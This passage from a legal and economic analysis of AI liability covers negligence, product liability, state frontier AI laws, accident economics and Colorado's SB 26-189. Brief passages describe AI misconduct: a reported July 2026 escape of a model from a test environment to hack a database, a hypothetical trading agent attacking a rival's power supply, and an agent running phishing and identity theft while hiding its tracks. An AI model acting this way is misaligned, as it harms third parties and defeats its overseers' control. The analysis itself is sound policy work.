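The small firm must also take reasonable care, but what counts as reasonable depends on its size. Nobody would expect it to test a frontier model for hacking ability, but it could reasonably have checked who its customer was and looked at its own usage logs. If the firm had removed the model's safeguards while adapting it, most of the fault could shift to the firm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable for a wrong diagnosis, but the original developer shouldn't be unless it had reason to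 expect carelessness.

**Causation.** The victims must also prove that the carelessness caused the damage. If the developer skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the victims would have to show that the tests would have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Showing only that the model helped with the attack would not be enough. Weil doubts that victims can always identify a specific precaution that would have prevented their injury.

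Courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to prove that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan notes that Calabresi's version of the rule is especially generous to plaintiffs, but finds the same tendency throughout negligence law. Under his rule, a developer that carelessly skipped its hacking tests would probably face a jury in Case B.

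The developer's best argument may be that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, using a rival's model or public information. That would be more convincing if the attacker were an experienced hacker than if they were a novice. The main evidence would be the records of the attacker's exchanges with the model, which the two defendants hold.

Finally, both firms would argue that the attacker's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the damage. This defence succeeded in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), where victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies over the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court held that the companies could not have foreseen the bombing and that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the injuries.

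But someone else's crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The anthrax laboratory can't blame the thief, because the risk of theft is why it needs good locks. Model developers would also struggle to call an attack like the one in Case B unforeseeable, since they have published warnings about this kind of misuse. The small firm could more plausibly say that it never imagined such attacks, unless its terms of use prohibited them.

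### Product liability

In theory, victims would not have to prove carelessness under product liability, but it applies only to products, and courts disagree about whether software is one. The judge in *Garcia* allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed, and a Missouri appeals court has held that Lyft's app is a product, but a California trial court has held that social media platforms are not products. A developer could also argue that information enabled the attacker to do harm, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not liable to readers who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on it.

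The defendant must also have sold the product or distributed it commercially. The model developer in Case B probably did, by selling access through the small firm. Ramakrishnan points out that many other routes to catastrophe involve no sale. A thief might steal the model, or a company might be using it only internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. Victims of an incident like that would have to sue for negligence instead. So would people harmed by an ordinary deployer, since a business that only uses a product hasn't sold it.

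States use two main tests for a design defect. Under one, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is nearly useless to people harmed by a criminal's use of the product. The product claim in *Gaines-Tabb* failed because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. In Case B the consumer was the attacker, and the product may have met the attacker's expectations.

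Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. California's standard jury instruction favours victims. Once they show that the design was a substantial factor in their harm, the defendant has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The victims could propose a model with stronger training to refuse harmful requests, or a filter that blocks requests about attacking infrastructure. The developer could reply that these changes would also hinder people who protect infrastructure, because they have to find the same weaknesses as attackers to fix them.

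This test works badly when the mistake wasn't in the design. Suppose the developer's software flagged the attacker's requests, and an employee glanced at the alert and dismissed it. The product worked, so it is hard to call it defective, but a jury could easily find the developer negligent. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about testing. Training finds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by trial and error, whereas engineers choose the shape of a fuel tank directly. The real complaint may therefore be that nobody tested the model properly.

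The developer can also argue that it supplied only a component, a defence Google might have raised in *Garcia*. Suppliers of general-purpose materials usually escape liability. A company called Vitek made jaw implants with DuPont's Teflon, and the implants broke apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because it had supplied a safe material with many uses and hadn't designed the implant.

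That case looks much like Case B, with a large supplier, a small maker that can't pay and victims who would otherwise get little. Two differences count against the developer. Teflon became dangerous because of what Vitek did with it, while the model could already attack infrastructure when the small firm got it, and the firm may have added little more than an interface. DuPont also couldn't watch what happened to its Teflon after the sale, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers handles every request. The defence should therefore work best for a developer that published its model's weights, if another firm then retrained the model heavily.

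The small firm can't use this defence, because it sold the finished product. It could be liable for a defect in a model it had no means of inspecting, and would then try to recover the money from the developer.

### Could a firm be liable for an AI as it is for an employee?

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this rule covered AI systems, victims wouldn't need to prove that any firm had been careless. It doesn't currently cover them, because only a person can be an employee, and courts treat software as a tool. Several scholars have proposed extending the rule to AI by analogy.

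The extension would do little for the victims in Case B. The attacker told the model what to do, so any liability as the model's employer would fall on the attacker.

Whether an AI agent counts as an employee would matter more if the deployer were innocent. Suppose an honest trading company tells an agent to increase its profits, and the agent decides by itself to knock out a competitor's power supply. If the agent counted as an employee, the company might have to pay, because the attack served its business. If the agent had instead attacked something unrelated to its task, the company probably wouldn't have to pay, since an employer isn't liable for what employees do purely for their own ends.

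Extending the rule to the model developer is harder. Ramakrishnan compares a downloaded model to a young person who gets job training from a charity. The charity doesn't have to pay for harm the trainee later causes while working for someone else. Judging the model's behaviour rather than the developer's can also be misleading. If an attacker persuades a model that a plan for a chemical weapon is needed for defence, the model may have been as careful as a reasonable person, so there is no wrong to attribute to anyone. But the developer may still have been careless if ordinary monitoring would have caught the attacker.

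Vicarious liability would help some victims who now have no claim. If a carelessly tested agent defrauds a stranger, the rule in *Robins* usually prevents a negligence suit because the loss is purely financial. Making the developer liable for the agent's "fraud" would avoid that problem. Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

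California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, prevents defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. Victims still have to show that the defendant itself did something wrong.

### How much the model developer would owe

Of the three, only the model developer has enough money to pay a large award. Suppose again that a jury puts 70% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the small firm and 10% on the developer. In California the developer would owe all of the recoverable property damage, because defendants there remain jointly liable for economic losses. In some states, a defendant that failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm also owes the attacker's share. Under that rule the developer would owe 80%. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, it would owe 10%.

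### What the state frontier AI laws add

Three states have enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, is different from the February bill that would exempt some developers from liability.

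| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Developers of frontier models; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or mass property damage |
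| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Can victims sue under it? | No | No | No |

New York's law was tougher when the governor signed it in December 2025. An amendment in March 2026 lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also replaced a test based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test for large developers.

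In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. New York's law expressly rules out private suits over violations, and so does the Illinois law, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. California's SB 53 provides for private suits only by employees whose company has punished or silenced them for reporting a danger. None of the three laws regulates the small firm in Case B, unless it trains frontier models itself.

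The laws could still help victims who sue for negligence. New York's law, like California's, leaves existing duties and remedies in place, so a developer can't defend itself just by showing that it complied. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the developer in Case B had promised to screen customers for hacking risks but hadn't, the victims could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

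Plaintiffs might have a stronger case in California, where courts can presume negligence under the evidence code when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. It is unsettled whether SB 53 counts as such a law. The legislature wrote in the bill's findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which may help plaintiffs argue that it does.

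Other provisions are less useful to victims. Under New York's law, a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible (in Case B, the attacker or the small firm). California and New York both exempt safety incident reports from public-records requests, so victims would have to seek them through the lawsuit. From 2028, the Illinois audits should produce an independent record of whether a developer followed its framework, though a clean audit would also be good evidence for the developer.

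Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. That may be true of safety frameworks and incident reports, but compensation still depends on each state's tort law.

### Is there a gap in the law, or only uncertainty?

Weil thinks existing law would leave nobody liable for some harms caused by AI. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that a careful user wouldn't notice. The user isn't negligent, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken. In that case nobody pays, although a person who did the same thing would be liable. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that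 would make the model developer pay in such cases if neither the user nor any firm that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the harm.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is smaller and that courts could mostly fix it. If a model plainly malfunctions, judges could let a jury infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless. That inference might help in Case B if the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests and it complied anyway. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough. A developer that looks hard for dangers creates evidence against itself, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators to make sure that developers look for dangers.

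"Uncertainty" seems the better description for the physical damage in Case B, because the victims have a recognised claim and each side has precedents for the disputed points. There is a real gap for the businesses that lost only sales, but it is much older than AI, and courts created it deliberately to limit liability.

The hardest case is one in which the developer took every reasonable precaution and its model still helped with the attack. Under negligence law the developer owes nothing, and the victims bear any losses that the attacker and the small firm can't pay for. Supporters of strict liability consider that a gap in the law. Opponents think a careful company shouldn't have to pay for someone else's crime.

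## Which party should pay, according to the economics of accidents?

To decide whether a careful developer should pay for an attack it couldn't prevent, economists who study accident law usually start with cost rather than fairness. They prefer the liability rule that minimizes the sum of accident losses and spending on prevention. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and a good rule gives whoever can take it a reason to do so.

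Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm to strangers, an expected loss of $10 million. The model developer can spend $2.5 million on further testing, which would cut the chance by four percentage points and prevent $4 million of expected loss. The deployer can pay staff $1 million to check the outputs, which would cut the chance by three points and prevent $3 million. Both precautions are worthwhile, and if both firms take them, the chance of harm falls to 3%. The total cost is then $6.5 million, of which $3.5 million is precautions and $3 million is the remaining expected loss.

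### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid accident costs most cheaply. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important work on tort theory in half a century.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972) summarized the reasoning in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. If nobody is sure whether an activity is worth its risks, the cost should fall on the party best placed to compare its benefits and risks. For accidents, that is usually the party that can avoid them most cheaply. If it is unclear who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most cheaply pay or persuade the right party to prevent accidents, because assigning the cost to the wrong party is then easy to correct. Besides efficiency, Calabresi and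 Melamed considered the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons", though they admitted that they found it hard to say what the latter were.

The idea can support strict liability. Under the Learned Hand test, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, so the court has to compare the two itself. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a strict liability test in which the court decides only which party was better placed to make that comparison, and that party bears the loss.

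In the example, the deployer is the cheaper avoider. It pays about $333,000 for each percentage point of risk it removes, while the developer pays $625,000. But if the deployer bears the whole loss, the developer has no reason to spend its $2.5 million and will skip a worthwhile precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, points out that the search for a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. That is sometimes true of AI. If an employer sets a filter that rejects everyone over 40, the employer can solve the problem alone by removing the filter. But where the developer's testing and the deployer's checks catch different failures, both firms should act.

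### When both parties can take care

Economists have a standard model for accidents that two people can help to prevent. In Shavell's version, an injurer spends *x* on care and a victim spends *y*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either spends more, and an accident causes harm *h*. The aim is to minimise *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

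If the injurer always pays, the victim takes no care, because compensation covers the whole loss. A negligence rule does better if courts set the required level of care at the efficient level. The injurer then takes that much care to avoid paying, and the victim also takes care because they expect to bear any loss that still occurs. Strict liability also leads both parties to take care if a careless victim loses the right to compensation.

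A developer and a deployer are two injurers, so the model doesn't fit them exactly, but much the same reasoning applies if courts hold each firm to its own standard. These are the results for the example:

| Rule | Does the developer take care? | Does the deployer take care? | Chance of harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | No | No | 10% | $10 million |
| Deployer pays everything | No | Yes | 7% | $8 million |
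| Developer pays everything | Yes | No | 6% | $8.5 million |
| Strict liability, split 50/50 | No | Yes | 7% | $8 million |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | 3% | $6.5 million |

In this example, an even split achieves no more than making the deployer pay everything. The developer's testing would cost $2.5 million and prevent $4 million of expected loss, but under an even split the developer would save only $2 million, so it won't test. The deployer still takes care, since it spends $1 million to save $1.5 million.

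Under negligence, each firm faces a much larger penalty for skipping its precaution. Suppose the deployer checks the outputs but the developer skips the testing. The chance of harm is then 7%, and the developer, as the only careless firm, faces up to $7 million in expected damages to save $2.5 million. Even if it owed damages only for accidents that the testing would have prevented, it would expect to pay $4 million. Both firms therefore take care. The strangers bear the remaining $3 million of expected loss because neither firm is careless.

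A different split of strict liability could also work. The developer takes care if its share exceeds 62.5%, and the deployer does if its share exceeds a third, so a 65/35 split would lead both to take care. But a court would have to know a lot about both firms to find that narrow range, and sometimes no split works. For example, if the testing cost $2.8 million, it would still be worthwhile, but the developer would need a share above 70%, which leaves less than the third the deployer needs.

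The developer's and deployer's shares of the loss can't add up to more than 100%, but a firm weighs a precaution correctly only if it bears the whole loss that the precaution would prevent. Similarly, Shavell (1980) proved in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that no liability rule based on care and harm can make both injurers and victims choose the right amount of an activity, such as driving or walking, because they can't both bear the entire loss.

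The state could solve this by charging both firms in full. In the example, the deployer would pay the victims $100 million and the developer would pay the state a $100 million fine. Each firm would then gain the full benefit of its own precaution. Shavell notes the equivalent solution for injurers and victims, in which injurers pay the state and victims bear their own losses. Victims receive no compensation under that solution, but injured strangers would receive it here because the deployer would pay them. The penalties in the state frontier laws are far too small to serve as the developer's fine.

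### What negligence misses

Negligence looks best in the table partly because the example assumes that courts know everything. Under strict liability with harmless bystanders, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to work out how much care was efficient and how much the firm took. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Nobody can prove this afterwards, so it can't be part of the legal standard, and a driver who wants only to avoid liability has no reason to check. It may be similarly difficult to prove how hard a developer's staff searched for dangerous behaviour in a model. A strictly liable developer would still have a reason to search, because it would pay for any harm caused by what it missed.

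Courts also rarely ask whether a careful person should have been doing the activity at all. Shavell imagines taxi drivers who drive carefully and so owe nothing to the pedestrians they still sometimes hit. Their fares don't include the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares would rise to cover that cost, and people would take fewer taxis.

The same problem arises if, as Weil predicts, courts won't ask whether a company should have built an AI system. Suppose the product in the example earns the two firms $5 million before precautions. After spending $3.5 million on care, they keep $1.5 million. Under negligence they owe nothing more and sell the product, even though it does $3 million of expected harm to strangers. Under strict liability they would lose $1.5 million overall, so they would withdraw it. Withdrawing it is the right outcome only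 if the product is worth just $5 million in total. If its users gain much more than they pay for it, strict liability could take a useful product off the market.

### When the deployer cannot pay

A firm can't lose more than it has, so the threat of damages has less effect on a small firm when the harm is very large. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell defines as the inability to pay fully for harm done.

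Suppose the possible harm is now $100 billion, fifty times the damage in Case B, and a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of it by 0.04 percentage points. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by $40 million (0.04% of $100 billion), so it would be well worth its cost to society.

A deployer with $50 million in assets won't spend $1 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.04 percentage points. The firm would go bankrupt whether it caused $50 million in damage or $100 billion, so the precaution saves it at most 0.04% of $50 million, or $20,000. Lawyers could call the decision negligent, but the victims still couldn't recover more than the firm's $50 million.

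Insolvency has less effect on smaller harms. In the $100 million example, a deployer with $50 million can't pay the full damages either, but its precaution still saves it $1.5 million and costs $1 million. It would stop taking care only if its assets fell below about $33 million. In Case A, where the applicants lost $1 million, most employers could pay the full amount.

For the $100 billion harm, the best target for liability is therefore likely to be the developer. A developer with $50 billion to lose would save $20 million by taking the same precaution, a thousand times as much as the deployer, so it would be willing to spend $1 million on it. If only the deployer could take the precaution, the developer would still have a reason to insist on it. It could write the precaution into its terms, demand proof of insurance, or cut off customers who refused. This follows Calabresi and Melamed's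 advice to find someone who can get the right party to act. The deployer may be the cheapest avoider, but the threat of damages has little effect on it, so it makes sense to hold the developer liable and let it put pressure on the deployer.

Proposals to make frontier developers strictly liable rely heavily on this reasoning. But holding developers liable only narrows the gap between the precautions that are worth taking for society and those the liable party would take. The developer with $50 billion would still refuse a precaution that cost $30 million, even though it would be worth taking for society. A start-up that trained a frontier model with other people's money might have little more to lose than the deployer. The reason to hold developers liable is that they often have the money and the control, and a court or legislature would have to check that they do.

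### When contracts and prices undo the legal split

So far we have assumed that each firm responds only to its own liability. In practice, developers and deployers have contracts with each other, which can completely change the outcome.

If the deployer in the $100 million example is liable for all damages, the developer has no legal incentive to test. But testing would cost the developer $2.5 million and save the deployer $4 million in expected damages. The deployer could therefore contract to pay the developer $3 million to test, and both would come out ahead.

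Firms can also offset a change in liability law by changing their prices. Suppose both firms take care and the deployer pays $20 million for access to the model. If the law then moves the remaining $3 million of expected damages from the deployer to the developer, the developer can raise the price to $23 million. The developer now compensates the victims, but the higher price covers its expected damages, and both firms are about as well off as before.

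Tsoy (2026) puts this argument in mathematical form in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the main setup, one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms. The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, each firm adds its own safety training, and the firms compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, but the developer still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

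The cost to a firm of each unit it produces is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the developer collects and *k* is the amount the firm adds. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Making the model safer reduces the *b* part of the cost but not the *a* part, which includes ordinary production costs.

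In an appendix, Tsoy assumes that the developer is liable too. If the law only divides the existing liability between the developer and the firms, safety spending and profits stay the same and only the access fees rise, because the parties bargain over the total accident costs, which the division doesn't change.

Adding new liability is different, because it increases the total. Some of the new cost is avoidable, which gives everyone a reason to spend more on safety. But new liability also makes the product less profitable, so the firms sell less of it and have less to gain from making it safer. In Tsoy's model, safety spending rises and falls with the profit margin (before avoidable accident costs) multiplied by the avoidable accident cost. With invented values of 0.5 and 0.01, the result is 0.005. If new liability adds 0.01 in avoidable costs, the result doubles to 0.01 and safety spending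 rises. If it instead adds 0.002 in avoidable costs and 0.2 in costs that no training could prevent, the result falls to 0.0036, and safety spending falls too. Liability for unpreventable accidents works like a tax on using the AI model. It won't make the AI model safer, but it may still be a good idea, since it discourages a harmful activity.

In the appendix, the developer and each firm can bargain over how much safety work the firm will do, as well as over the fee. This assumes they can agree on the amount and rely on the agreement. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes every firm can pay its bills.

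### When they don't

Calabresi and Melamed warned that bargaining fixes a bad legal rule only if the parties have perfect knowledge and face no obstacles to negotiation. Shavell illustrates the knowledge problem with restaurants that aren't liable for food poisoning. Diners will pay more to eat at a clean restaurant if they know how risky each one is. But if they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends money on hygiene can't charge more, so hygiene suffers at every restaurant.

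A deployer choosing between two models may be in the same position as the diners. If the deployer is liable and can't tell which developer did the testing, the careless developer can charge $2.5 million less and win the customer. Making the developer strictly liable solves this. The careless developer then faces $7 million in expected damages, assuming the deployer checks the outputs. The careful developer faces $3 million plus the $2.5 million for testing, so it can undercut its rival by $1.5 million. The deployer doesn't need to know the risk, because each developer's price includes the expected damages.

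But the developer can't see everything the deployer does either. If the developer pays for the harm, the deployer might promise to check the outputs and then not bother. A contract can require the checks, but that won't help much if the developer can't verify them.

**Bargaining power.** A developer's testing helps every firm that uses its model. Suppose a precaution costs the developer $8 million and saves each of ten customers $1 million. The precaution is worth taking, but if the developer can recover only half of each customer's saving through higher fees, it earns $5 million and won't take it. The customers would be willing to pay for it together, but they negotiate separately. Tsoy finds that developers may invest too little in safety for this reason. Shifting liability to the developer wouldn't help in that model, because the fees would adjust again. Tsoy suggests subsidising the developer's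 safety work, perhaps partly through taxes on the firms that benefit.

A powerful developer might also use its contracts to push liability onto small customers, as the Future of Life Institute says frontier developers do. Colorado's new law bans some of these indemnities. How much an indemnity weakens the developer's incentive to be careful depends on what victims can still claim. If they can sue the developer directly, it would still have good reason to be careful, because a small firm's indemnity would cover very little of a $100 billion loss.

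A developer and a deployer will agree to any precaution that saves them money jointly, but they have no financial reason to agree to one that only saves money for people outside their contract. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a $100 billion harm by 0.04 percentage points. If only the deployer is liable and it has $50 million, the two firms together can lose only $50 million, so the precaution is worth $20,000 to them, however well they negotiate. If the developer, which has $50 billion, is also liable, the precaution is worth about $20 million to them.

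The legal split can therefore matter a great deal even when contracts between the firms work perfectly. In Tsoy's appendix, dividing liability changes nothing because the two firms owe the same total either way. But making a rich developer liable alongside a poor deployer increases the amount victims can collect, so it counts as new liability in that model. Price adjustments are a strong argument against worrying too much about the exact split in Case A if the employer and the vendor are both solvent and well informed, but a weak argument in Case B.

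### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A rule aimed at one firm can also change what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a case in which a regulator sets minimum safety levels for a model developer, for a vendor that adapts the model to a particular use, or for both. The two firms then agree how to share the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the vendor can raise that level but not lower it. Either firm can walk away, but then both get nothing.

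In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose they share revenue equally:

| Minimum safety level | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
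| 0.49 for the vendor only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the vendor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the vendor adds 0.25 to whatever safety level the developer provides. The developer earns more by doing its share of the safety work, because otherwise the final level would be only 0.25 and its half of the revenue would fall to 0.125.

Now suppose the regulator requires the vendor's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the level it would have reached anyway. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the vendor has to make up the difference. The vendor accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit. The developer gives up a little revenue but saves all its safety costs, so it ends up richer, and the product is slightly less safe than it would have been with no rule.

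The loss of safety in this case is small, but it can be larger. With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 cuts safety by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety as long as both companies still find the product worth selling. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule for the vendor alone will make the product less safe.

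Requiring a minimum level of safety work from both companies can leave everyone better off, as the last row of the table shows. Each company would like the other to do more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so. The requirement makes both promises reliable. This might help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation, though they could have less flattering reasons.

The economic model makes the strong assumptions that customers pay more for safety, both companies obey the rules perfectly, and nobody gets hurt. It also assumes that the vendor can fully make up for the developer's missing safety work, which is doubtful if the danger comes from capabilities the AI model already has. Laufer and colleagues model safety floors, not damages, so their result doesn't show that making only deployers liable would reduce safety. The nearest legal equivalent is probably a negligence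 standard for the deployer alone, because it also requires one firm to reach a fixed level of safety whatever the other firm does.

Tsoy also tested safety floors and found that they did not reduce safety. In that model, a weak floor for downstream firms has no effect, and a stricter one never reduces safety spending, though it may drive firms to stop using AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's cost formula and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

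The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their revenue shares before the developer does any safety work, so the developer can cut back on that work and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so a developer that has cut back has to accept a lower one. A vendor that negotiates access to a finished model is closer to Tsoy's case, while a partnership that fixes revenue shares before training begins is closer to the case in which a weak rule backfires.

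## How does Colorado divide fault between developer and deployer?

Colorado's SB 26-189 divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination claims, and voids the most obvious kind of contract firms could use to undo that division. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaced an earlier Colorado law that never took effect, and commentators sometimes confuse the two laws' liability rules.

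### The 2024 Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

Developers would also have had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for discrimination, publish a summary of the systems they sold, and warn the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated. Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from some of these duties under certain conditions. Only the attorney general could have enforced the Act.

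Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations about its effect on innovation, according to Rice's *SB 189*, which compares the Act with its replacement. Efforts to rewrite the Act failed in 2025, and Polis then convened a working group. The legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The new law dropped the Act's duty of care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to take effect.

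Colorado's 2024 Act contains nothing on how to divide damages. It also ruled out private suits for violations, so the Act itself would have produced no damages to divide. Rice lists liability under existing law as "Not included" in the 2024 Act, and Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, also describes the new liability framework as absent from it. A table by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, another law firm, mistakenly lists "joint and several liability" under the 2024 Act and comparative fault under the new law, which would mean Colorado had taken a valuable protection away from victims.

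The phrase does appear in a bill from August 2025. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency* (2025) would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system facilitated. To avoid liability, a developer would have had to show that the deployer misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. The developer would also have had to show that it had specifically disallowed the misuse, or that it neither intended nor could have foreseen it. The enacted version dropped these provisions and only moved the 2024 Act's start date to 30 June 2026, according to Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025). The law firm may have confused the failed proposal with the Act.

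### Who counts as a developer

SB 26-189 applies to "covered" decision tools, meaning those that process personal data and whose output materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. Output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

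A company is a developer if it makes or sells a covered tool, makes a component meant for one, or substantially modifies other software into one. In Case A, the vendor is a developer and the employer is the deployer.

The model developer in Case A will often fall outside the definition. Its general-purpose model is a component of the vendor's tool, and a component maker counts only if it designed, marketed, configured or contracted the component for use in a covered tool, or did something similar. A company that sells the same model to everyone for any lawful purpose has arguably done none of these things. There is also an exception for a component maker if another firm builds the component into a covered tool without the maker's actual knowledge.

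"Actual knowledge" is a generous standard for model developers, because showing that they should have known doesn't meet it. The legislature used stricter wording elsewhere in the same statute, where an update to a covered tool is "material" if the developer knows "or reasonably should know" that it is likely to affect the tool's performance in a relevant way. The difference looks deliberate, and it gives model developers a reason not to ask what their customers are building.

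Some model developers will still be covered. If a developer's sales staff pitch the model to recruitment-software firms, or its engineers help the vendor set it up to score CVs, the developer has marketed or configured the model for hiring and knows about the tool. If the vendor is one of thousands of customers who signed up online, the developer is probably not covered. The outcome is less clear if the developer learns about the hiring tool a year after the vendor built it. The exception seems to depend on what the developer knew when the vendor integrated the model, but a court might treat each new version of the model as a new integration.

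SB 26-189 also excludes chatbots that answer questions or generate content, provided that nobody has marketed, configured or intended the chatbot for covered decisions and that its acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for them. A developer can meet the policy condition by adding a sentence to its terms. It has less control over the other condition, which depends on what "a person" intended and not only on what the developer intended. If an employer pastes CVs into a chatbot and tells it to rank them, the exclusion apparently no longer applies, and the employer would be a deployer. The chatbot's developer would probably still not be liable under the fault rule, which protects developers from uses they never intended.

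The Act does not cover Case B, because an attack on infrastructure is not a decision about anyone's job, home or loan, and the fault rule applies only to discrimination suits. The victims would have to rely on tort law, which the Act leaves in place.

### What the vendor must tell the employer

The vendor must give the employer a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful uses. It must also describe the tool's known limitations and, as far as it knows them, the categories of training data. It must explain how to use and monitor the tool and how to have a person review its results, and provide whatever the employer reasonably needs for its own notices to applicants. If the vendor makes a material update, it must tell the employer within a reasonable time.

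These duties are weaker than those in the 2024 Act, which would have required developers to disclose reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination as well as known ones, and to explain how they had evaluated the system. Under SB 26-189, a vendor that has never compared pass rates by age has no known age problem to report. Ramakrishnan worries that frontier developers create evidence against themselves by looking for dangers, and that worry therefore applies to hiring vendors too.

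The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain the tool's role and how to request more information, including the tool's name and its developer. The plaintiff in *Mobley* already knew whose software had processed his applications. Applicants who don't know could use this notice to find out which vendor to sue, but they wouldn't learn how the tool treated other applicants. Applicants can also have incorrect personal data corrected, and they can get a human review if that is commercially reasonable.

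Only the attorney general enforces these duties. Until 2030, a firm generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

### The fault rule, clause by clause

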